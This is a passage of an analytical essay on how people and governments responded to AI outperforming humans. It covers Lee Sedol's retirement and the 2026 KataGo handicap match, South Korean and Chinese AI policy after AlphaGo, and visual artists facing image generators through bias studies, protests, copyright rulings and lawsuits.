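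The gains may reach players the old system served less well. A young player without strong opponents nearby can now learn more from an AI program than from any master, and MIT Technology Review reports progress especially among women. The same programs make cheating easy, as chess engines did. In 2020 the Korea Baduk Association, which oversees professional Go in South Korea, suspended a 13-year-old professional for a year because she had used an AI program during an online game.

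### Why Lee Sedol retired

Lee submitted his retirement letter on 19 November 2019, aged 36. He had been a professional for 24 years and won 18 international titles, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019). He told the news agency Yonhap that with AI in the game he would not be at the top even if he became number one, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Newspapers around the world reported that a champion had quit because of a machine, and he has become the standard example of withdrawal.

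The timing complicates this story, because Lee retired more than three and a half years after the match. When he first lost, he said AlphaGo "made me realize that I must study Go more", which sounds like the start of adoption. But the programs kept getting stronger. Courthouse News' *Go Grandmaster Retires, Says Computers 'Cannot Be Defeated'* notes that a later, self-taught AlphaGo beat its predecessor by 100 games to none. If Lee had hoped in 2016 to catch up, he would have had less reason to by 2019.

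Lee also had a dispute with the professional players' association that had nothing to do with computers. He left it in May 2016, two months after the match, objecting among other things to the share of members' prize money that it kept. In 2019 the Korea Baduk Association limited its tournaments to members of the players' association, so Lee could no longer compete in them unless he rejoined. He may well have meant what he told Yonhap, but the dispute had already partly forced his decision to retire.

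His age probably mattered too. Half of the professionals in Choi and colleagues' data were under 27, and the results suggest that younger players learned from the programs faster than players of his generation. AI may therefore have made it harder for him to beat them, though he did not mention this. If so, it would have contributed to his retirement even if he had not cared about being second to a machine.

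Lee has described the defeat very differently in later interviews. The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling* reports that in 2024 he told the New York Times that losing to AI had meant, in a sense, that "my entire world was collapsing". He had thought of Go as an art and an extension of his own character. He worried that others would go through the same thing, and that people would stop admiring originality. "Since AI came, a lot of that has disappeared," he said in the version of the interview that The Star published as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024).

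In April 2026, ten years after the match, Lee Sedol sounded almost grateful for it. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* quotes him calling it "an incredible stroke of luck" that showed him how limited his perspective had been. Four months later he told a conference that he too had lost his job to AI and that there was no need to panic, according to Yeon (2026), in *I Too Lost My Job to AI*. By October he was starring in a five-part television series, *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, in which he washes the windows of tall buildings and delivers yogurt drinks. Despite the show's title, he has kept busy since retiring. Lee Yoon-seo (2026), in *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo. Now he's navigating 'unemployed' life*, lists university lectures, board games he has designed and appearances on a Netflix survival show.

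The remarks could all be true, since a person can be crushed by something and later be glad of it. But Lee made some of them alongside the company whose AI beat him and others to promote a programme about being out of work, and a decade of retelling will have shaped his account. The 2019 interview deserves the most weight because it is closest in time to his decision to retire.

Lee's loss, like the chess players', was mostly symbolic, because the prize money did not disappear. In 2020, the year after he left, Shin Jin-seo won about $920,000 in prizes and the Japanese champion Iyama Yuta won about $1.18 million, according to Choi and colleagues. Lee describes losing the meaning of being the best, which was evidently a heavy loss for him. Shin, who was 15 when AlphaGo beat Lee and developed as a professional alongside programs he could not beat, has still found a career in Go.

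### The 2026 handicap match

In July 2026 Shin played KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul. He began each game with two stones on the board, and KataGo received almost none of the usual compensation for moving second. Together these gave him a lead of about 18 points and, on paper, a 99% chance of winning. Even so, Guancha's *Given Two Stones, the World's Top-Ranked Korean Player Beats AI* (2026), citing Yonhap, reports that people in the profession would have considered one win a success. Morse explains these low expectations by noting that FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals who have the same head start.

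Shin lost the first game heavily, then won the second by 4.5 points after 299 moves and the third by 11.5 points. He received 250 million won and a luxury car. In South Korea, Kwon (2026) reported the result in *Shin's Move Surpasses AI* as hope for "human intelligence", ten years after the shock of AlphaGo.

The conditions favoured Shin in other ways. He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, according to the Yangcheng Evening News' *Shin Jin-seo Defeats KataGo* (2026). Morse adds that the organisers had turned down some of the settings that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games. Morse was still astonished by the third game, in which Shin gave up only about seven points of his lead. Taken literally, that result would mean Shin could almost match KataGo without a handicap, which Morse doesn't believe.

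Everyone involved knew that Shin had a head start, and a player who accepts two stones concedes that his opponent is stronger, so it would be unfair to call the celebration denial. Handicaps are an old custom in Go. They give the weaker player a chance to win, and they measure how far behind that player is. Before 2016 people asked whether a machine could beat the best human, but professionals can now ask how many stones the best human needs, and people will pay to see the answer. The sponsors reportedly plan to repeat the match every year and make KataGo harder to beat each time.

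Shin won partly by imitating KataGo. In the second game he chose a famous, very complicated *joseki* that fills a whole corner, leaving the machine less room to catch up. Morse thinks KataGo's calculations treated the sequence as one where humans were likely to make mistakes. Shin had already memorised the correct moves from KataGo.

### Is Go still popular?

A match with a car as a prize shows that Go still has rich admirers, but it is little evidence of how many people play. Lee wrote in *8 years later*, an essay for Google, whose program had beaten him, that Go became even more popular in South Korea after 2016. He also wrote that students can now learn far more by studying with AI, which is a reason to expect lasting interest. But Google stood to benefit from publishing that view, and curiosity after a televised match may not have lasted.

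Other signs from South Korea are less encouraging. In his August 2026 interview, Shin said that one of his goals, alongside ten major titles, was to restore the vitality of the Go world, which suggests he thinks it has lost some. The government has spent about 30 billion won over nine years to promote Go. Jeong (2026), in *30 Billion Won of Government Money for Go over Nine Years*, reports that nobody can say clearly what the money achieved, and that officials divided it more or less mechanically between two Go organisations.

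None of this evidence includes counts of players, students or viewers, and there is even less evidence for China and Japan. Morse says that online games between leading professionals and AI programs draw good audiences, many of them on the Chinese server Fox. In Japan, professionals were slower to learn from the machines, but their biggest prizes remained among the richest in the game. If Go is losing players in any of these countries, AlphaGo is only one possible cause. Video games and smartphones could also have drawn children away, even if Lee had beaten AlphaGo.

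## South Korea's and China's policy responses to AlphaGo

Lee Sedol lost the last game of his match on 15 March 2016. Two days later, the South Korean government announced that it would invest a trillion won in artificial intelligence. In July 2017, less than eight weeks after Ke Jie's defeat, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI.

After AlphaGo beat their national champions, South Korea and China mostly tried to build better AI themselves rather than increase oversight of the companies that build it. Both were already investing in AI before the matches, so it is hard to tell how much the defeats influenced their policies.

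### South Korea's trillion won

The South Korean government promised 1 trillion won (about $840 million) for AI research over five years, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. Part of the money would support a research centre that several companies were setting up near Seoul. President Park Geun-hye also announced a new council to overhaul the country's research and development. In August the council chose AI as one of five areas for economic growth and backed a further AI project worth 768 billion won.

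Much of the promised trillion won was not new money. In *A Study on Setting Investment Priorities for Intelligent Information*, Lee Dong-wook of KISTEP, the state institute that evaluates research spending, used the 2016 budget to project what the government would have spent on AI anyway. He estimated about 744 billion won by 2020, which left roughly 260 billion, or a quarter of the promised sum, as extra.

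Little of the South Korean government's existing AI budget was for machine learning, the method behind AlphaGo. In 2016 the government budgeted 135.2 billion won for what it classed as AI, including 47.6 billion for brain science and 2.9 billion for machine learning. The experts Lee Dong-wook surveyed ranked machine learning as the most important of the core technologies.

He also described how applicants rushed to get the new money, and how some made existing projects look like AI projects. The experts he consulted wanted long-term funding for basic research and better conditions for highly trained researchers. They advised against crash courses and new professional certificates.

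Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told the NZ Herald that investing in AI became "a popular government catchphrase" only after the Go match, and that the government had given AI little attention before. The budget figures partly contradict him, but a government can fund a subject for years without its leaders talking about it, and the match clearly led South Korea's leaders to talk about AI more.

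Some Korean specialists were asking for a national AI policy before the match. *Trend Analysis and National Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, 2016) compared South Korea with other leading countries and recommended long-term research, help for companies and training for specialists. Kim submitted the paper on 15 February 2016, more than three weeks before Lee's first game. By then AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was public, but no Korean had lost to it. Kim worried most that competitors would squeeze South Korea from both sides.

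### What South Koreans worried about

The defeat upset many people in South Korea. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* repeats a Korean Go correspondent's description of the evening after a loss: "Last night was very gloomy. Many people drank alcohol." It also quotes analysts who thought South Korea was far behind China and the United States and would struggle to keep up.

In *Analysis of Subject Category on Artificial Intelligence Discourse in Newspaper Articles*, Lee Soo-sang (2017) sorted 1,210 passages from 525 articles on AI by subject. The articles appeared in one conservative and one progressive South Korean newspaper from January 2016 to June 2017. Uses of AI, such as medicine and self-driving cars, were the subject of 305 passages, and company news was the subject of 180. Only 58 were about the future of jobs and 33 about harmful side effects.

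Journalists covering the trillion-won plan compared national budgets. They reported that the United States was spending $3 billion over ten years on its BRAIN Initiative and Europe €1 billion on its Human Brain Project, while South Korea's best-known AI project, Exobrain, had 107 billion won (about $90 million). The American and European programmes were mainly brain research, so the comparison was poor, but it made the defeat look like evidence that South Korea was losing a race.

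Some journalists raised questions of oversight, asking who should be liable when a robot causes an accident, whether governments should tax robots, and whether countries should ban autonomous weapons as they had banned chemical ones. The public debate included rules for AI from early on, but much less of it was about rules than about products and companies.

Workers were more concerned about their jobs, a realistic threat rather than a symbolic one. Lee Soo-sang cites an October 2016 report by a state employment institute, which surveyed 1,006 people in 23 occupational groups. Of these, 44.7% expected AI and other advanced technology to reduce the number of jobs in their own occupation, 42.3% expected no change and 13% expected more jobs. The share expecting losses was 81.8% in finance and insurance but 13.6% in social welfare and religious work.

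SGGP's *S. Koreans worried 4th industrial revolution will threaten jobs* describes a later Korea Press Foundation poll of 1,041 adults about the "fourth industrial revolution," a popular name for the economic changes that AI and robots may bring. Of those polled, 89.9% expected it to shrink the job market, but 82.6% thought it would benefit mankind. The top three answers on what the government should do were better secondary education (23.6%), help with unemployment and welfare (21.6%), and support for new technology (19.7%), none of which involves controlling AI companies.

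The polls can't show that the match caused these worries. The 2016 survey did not compare opinion before and after the match, and in January 2016 the World Economic Forum had already published a widely reported forecast that the rich countries would lose about five million jobs by 2020. But the polls do suggest that a government wanting to please frightened voters in 2016 would have found more demand for schools and welfare than for AI rules.

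### The match that China did not broadcast live

China's government, by contrast, banned live coverage of its own champion's match shortly before Ke Jie's first game on 23 May 2017, even though Chinese media had covered the preparations heavily. According to a directive that circulated online, the games "may not be broadcast live in any form, without exception", and the ban included text commentary and photographs. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017) reports that fans were angry. Mcdonald (2017), in *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match*, reports that censors also blocked Google's online broadcast, so few people in China could watch a game that was available abroad.

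There is only weak evidence that the ban was a form of denial by the state, although Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) presents it as Beijing's usual way of hiding a champion's humiliation. To conceal the defeat, the government would also have had to suppress the result. But Chinese news outlets and social media still reported the match widely, as Fortune (2017) noted, and Ke himself posted about it to his 3.5 million followers on the social network Weibo.

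Officials may have been more worried about Google than about humiliation. The company had largely left China in 2010, and the authorities blocked its main services. It was now trying to return, and its parent company's chairman, Eric Schmidt, attended the first game alongside Chinese officials. A live broadcast would have shown Google's logo to a huge Chinese audience for hours. Concern about Google explains a ban on live video better than fear of humiliation does, but it doesn't explain the ban on text commentary as well.

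Not everyone in Chinese Go felt humiliated. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* describes Jianlun Qian, who taught Go to about 50 preschool children in the town where Ke played. Lee's defeat in 2016 had given Qian a sense of crisis. When Ke lost fourteen months later, Qian said he was indifferent to the result and was thinking about how AI could help his teaching. He is only one teacher, however, and he was speaking at an event that Google's DeepMind had organised.

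### The "Sputnik moment"

In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee called Ke's match China's "Sputnik moment", the event that set off the country's rush into AI. He was comparing it to the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which shocked the United States into spending heavily on science and space.

Other writers use the same phrase but disagree about the date. A Star Tribune review of the book placed the moment on 27 May 2017, when Ke lost his last game, while an article for the Council on Foreign Relations placed it in March 2016, when Lee Sedol lost. Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* also gives the 2016 match as the first of two events that prompted China's plans. In it, Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls the match "a watershed moment, because it was broadcast all throughout China",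 but Axios wrote that Beijing had blocked live coverage of both matches.

The Chinese State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) is dated 8 July, six weeks after Ke Jie's last game against AlphaGo, though the government did not publish it until 20 July. Officials could hardly have drafted a national strategy running to 2030 and agreed it across the ministries in six weeks. Lee Sedol's defeat came sixteen months before the plan, early enough to have influenced it.

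Kai-Fu Lee also ran a venture capital fund that invested in Chinese technology companies, so a story of national awakening was good for his business. The dates count against the version that depends on Ke's defeat, but his account of the wider excitement among investors has more support. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (August 2017) described investors' diaries filled with start-up meetings, frequent AI conferences, and advertisements in the Shanghai metro for English lessons taught by AI.

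### Plans that came before the defeats

The Chinese government published a three-year AI programme in May 2016, two months after Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo and a year before Ke Jie did. CSET translated it as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. Lee's defeat may have sped up the programme, but officials wrote it to carry out a 2015 State Council policy on using the internet to modernise industry. That policy came before the public knew that AlphaGo had beaten any professional.

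Chinese officials also justified the 2017 plan as part of long-standing economic policy. China Daily's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) reports that Wang Zhigang, the vice minister of science and technology, called it a major step in the country's "innovation-driven development strategy". An official would probably say this even if AlphaGo's victory had alarmed his superiors, so his statement is weaker evidence than the dates.

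The United States also made plans for AI in 2016, although no American champion had lost to AlphaGo and an American company owned it. The White House published a national plan for AI research and a report on preparing for AI in October, then a report on automation and the economy in December. South Korea's state software policy institute, SPRi, listed these papers beside Chinese, Japanese and Korean plans under the heading "competition between national strategies". Japan had set up an AI strategy council in April 2016, though AlphaGo never played a match there.

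So governments made AI plans in the same year whether their champion had lost, their company had won or they had only watched. This is strong evidence that a national defeat wasn't necessary. AlphaGo could still have been a cause, because officials in Washington and Tokyo had seen the same match and could learn from it that machine learning had become much more powerful. That was a good reason to invest in it, even for a country whose pride wasn't hurt.

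### Safety and ethics in the plans

Two of the American research plan's seven aims were to understand the ethical, legal and social effects of AI and to make AI systems safe and secure. The broader October report also discussed fairness, safety and regulation. The US government therefore gave explicit attention to oversight even though its side had won, which suggests that a state doesn't need a humiliating defeat to take the risks seriously.

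South Korea addressed the AI industry and the social effects of automation in separate strategies. The March 2016 strategy, issued two days after the match, was about building an industry. According to the World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?*, the science ministry promised a second strategy by the end of the year to deal with automation's wider effects on society. The government issued it on 27 December 2016, nine months after the match (Sung and Hwang, 2017, *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*). Between the two strategies, Lee Dong-wook's experts were still asking for a forum to work on regulation, ethics and responsibility.

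China's State Council covered both developing AI and overseeing it in one document, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The council's first stated aims included a "first-mover advantage" in AI, and it wanted China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a timetable for oversight. It wanted the first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, and a basic set of laws and the ability to assess and control AI's risks by 2025. The council also called for rules on who is accountable when AI causes harm, a code of conduct for developers, and tougher penalties for misusing personal data.

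On paper, these commitments were serious and more specific than a routine mention of ethics. But they would make companies accountable to the government without making the government accountable to anyone else. In the same plan, the State Council recommended using AI to predict threats to public security and maintain social stability. It also saw oversight as compatible with competition because it expected clear rules to help the industry grow.

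### Defeat or rivalry between states?

The comparison with Sputnik, which Lee Soo-sang also found in the Korean press, supports the view that rivalry drove these responses. Sputnik alarmed Americans because a rival country had built it and because, as the Council on Foreign Relations article points out, it showed both that rockets mattered and that the United States was behind. It did not outperform any human at a skill. Similarly, South Korea's and China's plans treated AI as something foreigners were better at making, rather than treating AlphaGo's wins as a loss for humanity. If a Chinese company had built AlphaGo, Beijing would probably have celebrated Ke's defeat.

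Rivalry over AI has also outlasted the shock of the match. A year after it, Korea Exposé found that many South Korean companies were waiting for proof that they could make money before investing. In August 2026 the government's new AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, again argued that the country must develop its own AI. He cited American export controls, which had covered Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June and could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks, vows push*). Two months later, Yoo (2026), in *Turning AI promises into lasting capabilities*, observed that the government was finding it easier to announce large investments than to persuade companies and taxpayers of their value.

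Lee Sedol's defeat had its clearest effect in South Korea, where it determined when the government made its announcement and how much attention the announcement received. It may also explain some of the additional 260 billion won, though Kim's paper shows that specialists were already pressing for more money. In China, Lee's defeat may have made senior officials more receptive to plans that others were already preparing, but Ke's loss came too late to explain the 2017 plan. Rivalry with other states explains why both governments chose to compete better than the defeats do.

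## Visual artists and image generators

Image generators such as Midjourney, DALL·E and Stable Diffusion produce a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Since 2022, clients have been able to use these programs instead of hiring someone to make a picture. Illustrators and photographers can therefore lose customers to machines, which happened to few chess and Go players.

Image generators clearly outperform artists on speed and price. A generator makes a picture in about a minute for a few cents, while an illustrator may need several days and has to charge enough to live on. Quality is harder to compare because art has no equivalent of winning a match. The closest substitute is a blind comparison, in which people judge pictures without knowing which ones a machine made.

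In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of artworks, one by a human and one by DALL·E 2, without saying which was which. People preferred the AI-generated works. A separate group, asked to pick out the AI-generated work in each pair, did better than chance.

In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them made with AI, and asked readers to guess which were which. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people in *Beauty Is Human* and found that they judged 60.6% of the pictures correctly on average. Among the 9,152 who named a favourite and guessed its origin, 55.6% had chosen an AI picture, a slight preference given that 52% of the pictures were AI-made.

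The blog's organiser got the AI pictures from people who make AI art and left out any with obvious faults, such as malformed hands. The test therefore shows that carefully chosen AI pictures can compete with well-regarded human ones, at least among the readers of one blog. It provides little evidence about a generator's typical output, or about commissioned work, where an illustrator may have to draw the same rabbit on 24 pages of a children's book and shorten its ears when the author asks.

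Paintings by newer generators are harder to detect. Wang, Cao and colleagues made 200 paintings with Gemini 3 Pro Image for *Where does the bias begin?* (2026) and paired them with human paintings. They told more than 240 people that their pay would depend on spotting the AI painting in each pair. For most of the AI paintings, people did no better than guessing.

### Two prizes and a protest

In August 2022 Jason Allen, who ran a games company, won first prize in a digital art category for emerging artists at the Colorado State Fair. He had made his picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, with Midjourney and named the program on his entry. The judges later said they had not known Midjourney was an AI program, but would have given him the prize anyway. The judging was close to a blind comparison, though with very few judges and few competitors.

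Allen told the New York Times, "Art is dead, dude. It's over. A.I. won. Humans lost." One $300 prize at a state fair does not show that. Some of his critics compared him to someone who enters a robot in the Olympics. These critics were not in denial about the machine's ability. They accepted that it could win, since there is no reason to ban a robot that would lose. They wanted a competition for humans only, like the ones chess players already have.

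Allen adopted an image generator and also redefined the skill. He said he had worked through at least 624 prompts before editing the result, and he considered this the work of an artist. People who use a machine can also have a reason to change what counts as making a picture, although redefinition is usually associated with those who lose to one.

The ArtStation protest in December 2022 was collective resistance. Artists use ArtStation, a portfolio site, to find work in films and games, and many were angry that it displayed AI pictures beside their own. They filled the site with copies of a crossed-out "AI" sign. ArtStation continued to allow AI pictures but introduced a "NoAI" tag, which artists could add to their work to tell developers not to train on it. Some artists deleted their portfolios, withdrawing from the platform but not necessarily from art.

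Some of the protesters wanted the site to remove AI pictures, and some objected that AI companies had used their portfolios to build the generators. A ban on AI pictures would have satisfied the first group but would not have addressed the use of portfolios for training.

In April 2023 the German photographer Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated picture of two women, then refused the prize. He said he had entered to find out whether competitions were ready for AI images, and concluded they were not. The organisers replied that he had told them he used AI but had misled them about how much.

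Eldagsen's statement that AI is not photography relied on the established meaning of photography, recording light from something in front of a camera, and not on a standard changed after a machine had met it. He used image generators enthusiastically in his own work but thought AI pictures should have separate competitions. Allen's critics wanted much the same rule, although they objected to the technology Eldagsen had adopted.

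### The same picture with a different label

To measure how much people mark down a picture because a machine made it, psychologists show identical pictures with different labels, so any difference in the ratings must come from the label. They often report this disclosure penalty as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two average ratings divided by a measure of how much the ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Researchers calculate *d* in slightly different ways, so figures from different studies are only roughly comparable.

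In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed 149 people 30 AI-generated pictures, each randomly labelled as human-created or AI-created. The AI label lowered ratings of liking and beauty only slightly (by 0.17 and 0.22), but lowered ratings of profundity and estimated financial worth more (by 0.47 and 0.61).

In a second study of 148 people, Bellaiche and colleagues also asked how much emotion, personal meaning, story and effort viewers saw in each picture. When they compared ratings that were equal on these points, the AI label no longer lowered liking, or slightly raised it, except for pictures that viewers thought had taken the most effort. The label may therefore work mainly by changing what people believe went into a picture.

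That need not be prejudice. In an earlier experiment that Bellaiche and colleagues cite, people preferred artworks labelled as originals to identical ones labelled as forgeries. The forgery label makes human work less appealing too, and it would be odd to call someone who buys an original biased against forgers.

In *Defending humankind* (2023), Millet, Buehler and colleagues report four experiments with 1,708 people in total. Participants rated the same work as less creative, and felt less awe at it, when it was labeled as AI-made. These effects were larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. Millet and colleagues concluded that people mark down AI art to defend a shaken belief in human uniqueness, which would be a response to a distinctiveness threat. But someone who has always thought creativity requires a human mind would give the same ratings without feeling threatened.

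In *Will people embrace AI art?* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues told 120 Chinese students that an illustration company was considering an AI model. Half the students read that the model would assist the company's artists. The other half read a more threatening version, in which it would replace some of the artists if it performed well. The students then chose between pairs of pictures labelled as the work of employees or of AI. Both groups chose the human-labelled pictures more often, but this preference was much stronger among students who had read about replacement (*d* = 1.26).

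This is one of the largest effects in the research, but it may reflect solidarity with the employees rather than how threatened the students felt. The students had just read that the company might cut artists' jobs if the AI did well, and choosing the employees' pictures was a way to help them. The experiment can't separate this motive from a change in taste.

In another of their experiments, with 60 students, the penalty ranged from 0.63 for creativity to 0.92 for aesthetic value. The penalty also seems to be specific to art. When Zhang and colleagues asked 102 students to judge proposed uses for new materials, such as making belts from a flexible resin, an AI label made no significant difference.

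Wang and colleagues found a penalty of about 0.42 among 65 people who saw two labelled pictures side by side, a format they chose because it makes the labels hard to ignore. In their next experiment, with 126 students, some saw each picture for half a second while remembering a four-digit number, and others had at least five seconds and instructions to think about its meaning. The penalty was 0.11 points on a seven-point scale for the hurried group and 0.45 for the others. People seem to mark a picture down when they look for an intention behind it, rather than as soon as they see the label, though the hurried group may simply have had less chance to take the label into account.

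In a third experiment, with 127 people, a neutral description of about 30 words beside each picture reduced the penalty. A museum caption might do the same. However, GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, so a second AI system helped the viewers who found more meaning in the pictures.

The results also depend on how researchers ask the question. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025) found a preference for human art when 102 people chose between two works, but could not reliably detect one when 250 people used a rating scale (*Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*).

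De Rooij's *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025) combined the results of earlier experiments. The average penalty was small for emotion and liking (27 studies) and moderate for meaning and interpretation (26 studies), much as Bellaiche and colleagues had found. The penalty for basic visual qualities such as colour was also small, but that estimate came from only six studies. The results varied so much that de Rooij doubted the bias was a fixed feature of how people see art.

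*Bias against AI art is so deep* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the penalty was weaker among younger people, and in laboratories and galleries than online. De Rooij told Dolan that the resistance may fade, as it did with photography. He also said that many experiments present AI as an independent artist, whereas artists mostly use it as a tool. If so, the experiments may exaggerate the penalty artists would face for admitting they use AI.

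Outside experiments, pictures often have no label and people have to guess who or what made them. In the test that Chen and colleagues analysed, people who most disliked AI art were a little better than its keenest supporters at telling AI art from human art. Even so, 47% of them chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, and 80% of those who did thought a human had made it. This shows that their dislike of AI art didn't come only from how the pictures look. Someone can, without hypocrisy, admire a picture and still object to how a company built the program that made it.

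### Did artists leave?

Some artists announced that they were leaving platforms, but announcements don't show how many left. Studies of uploads are better evidence, although none of them establishes why a particular artist stopped posting.

*At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) tracked uploads from January 2021 to October 2023, using a random sample of 250 artists with more than 2,000 followers. Uploads fell on ArtStation but rose on DeviantArt, a larger and more amateur site. Uploads also rose overall on Danbooru, an archive of anime pictures, but fell among artists whose work was there before 2022.

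The fall in uploads among seniors would probably have happened without AI, because people leave any website as they get bored, change jobs or have children. Nobody new can join a group defined by having posted before 2022, so its uploads tend to shrink, while newcomers make up for the losses in the overall total. To show that generators drove artists away, researchers would need to show that seniors left faster than earlier generations had.

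Pixiv, a Japanese illustration site, shows less sign of artists leaving. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) found that the number of people posting their first work rose from about 4,000 to 5,000 a week after AI pictures arrived. Established artists stayed active, but their share of the site's work shrank because new AI users posted so much. Artists who keep posting may still lose viewers because they have more pictures to compete with.

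The number of new creators on Pixiv recovered after the site adopted stricter rules on AI in May 2023. The researchers suggest that a site without such rules may discourage newcomers who make their own pictures. If they are right, the rules that protesters demanded on ArtStation may help a platform's business as well as its artists.

Adoption is harder to measure because people have a reason to hide it. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) counted posts in art forums on Reddit during 2022. Posts whose creators said they had used AI peaked around August and then declined, while posts that other users suspected of being AI-generated stayed common for longer. Perhaps users were hiding their use of AI to avoid the disclosure penalty, or perhaps viewers had become suspicious of honest work. Artists who are falsely accused have no equivalent of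 the tournament official who might clear a chess player.

### Consent, copying and income

Artists also have complaints that don't depend on how people feel about being outperformed. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* describes appropriation, job losses and unclear copyright as central issues in the debate over AI art. Wang and colleagues, who study the dislike of AI art as a bias, accept that worries about consent and lost work are legitimate.

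The complaints about consent and copying come from how companies build image generators. A developer collects captioned pictures, often billions of them, mostly from the web. It adds random visual noise to each picture and trains a program to remove the noise, using the caption as a guide. The trained program can then turn pure noise and a new caption into a new picture. The developer has to copy the pictures to train the program, and the developers of the early generators did not ask most of the artists for permission.

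Consent would be an issue however well or badly the generators drew. If a company copied an illustrator's whole portfolio without asking and used it to build a program that drew badly, she could still object to the copying. Her objection would be just as fair if the program drew better than she did and hurt her pride.

The companies usually reply that human artists also learn from other people's pictures without paying for each one. Artists answer that no student can study billions of pictures or produce thousands of imitations a day. Both points are reasonable, and they are about the rules for using other people's work, not whether a machine can make good art.

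An illustrator who complains that she is losing income to an image generator admits that clients find its pictures good enough, which is almost the opposite of denial. Psychologists would call this a realistic threat, and some evidence suggests it is well founded. In a January 2024 survey of its members by the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, 26% of illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Those who had lost work may have been more likely to respond.

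Losing customers to a cheaper competitor is not in itself unjust. Photography put many portrait painters out of work, and few people now think governments should have banned cameras. Illustrators have a stronger case than the painters did, because companies built image generators partly from the illustrators' own pictures. This is why illustrators who complain about lost income usually also complain that companies used their work without consent.

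### Copyright for a machine's picture

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler built a program called the Creativity Machine, which made a picture titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Thaler tried to register the copyright with the machine as the author. The US Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 a federal appeals court upheld its decision, ruling that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright.

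On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). This left the appeals court's ruling in place, but the Supreme Court did not endorse it. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) points out that the justices could still consider the question in a later case.

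The Copyright Office had required a human author for decades before image generators existed, so it did not adopt the rule to keep creativity for humans once machines could draw. The rule also does not depend on quality, so a child's scribble can qualify for copyright even though a superb picture made by a machine alone cannot.

Thaler's case was unusually simple because he said the machine had worked alone. Most people who use generators write prompts, choose among the results and edit them, and they want to be recognised as the authors. Allen, for example, sued in 2024 after the Copyright Office refused to register his State Fair picture the year before because he would not give up his claim to the parts Midjourney had generated.

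The rule gives artists some commercial protection. A company that wants to stop competitors from copying its new mascot has a reason to pay a person to draw it. But the rule doesn't restrict what developers may copy for training, which is the subject of most of the artists' lawsuits.

### Lawsuits and lobbying

Three artists, including the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, filed the first copyright class action against image-generation companies in January 2023. The defendants are now Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. Nearly four years later, no court has decided whether the companies broke the law. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the judge has set a hearing for 29 September 2027 on whether the artists can sue on behalf of a larger group and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. There is no trial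 date. The artists asked for the latest extension, and Stability AI opposed it.

In October 2026 Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked a court to dismiss a suit over about 104,000 photographs of cars. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), they argue that the training was fair use, an exception in US law that allows some copying without permission. They also argue that the claims came too late, and that the generated pictures copy only a photographic "look". The last argument matters to illustrators because copyright protects particular pictures and not a general style, so an artist could win on training and still be unable to stop people from imitating her.

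Other artists have had trouble getting their lawsuits started. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action in which a 3D artist accused Meta of removing copyright information from art it used for training. The artist can amend the claim and try again.

Film studios have also sued, with far more money to spend, but they may not be reliable allies for artists. Grant (2026) reports in *Midjourney strikes back* that Midjourney has demanded that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros reveal how they use AI themselves. A studio could win its case against Midjourney, license its own films to an AI company and then hire fewer artists. That would resolve the studio's complaint about copying but not the artists' complaint about income.

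Artists have also lobbied for new laws. In December 2022, the month of the ArtStation protest, the Concept Art Association began raising money to hire a lobbyist in Washington. Karla Ortiz, an illustrator and one of the three artists who brought the 2023 class action, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI companies should get artists' consent, credit them and pay them. In 2024 the association supported a bill that would have made companies disclose the copyrighted works in their training data, but Congress did not pass it. Artists wanted the disclosure to find out whose pictures a company had copied, but it would also have let regulators and outside researchers check what went into a model.

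## Writers, readers and machine-written prose

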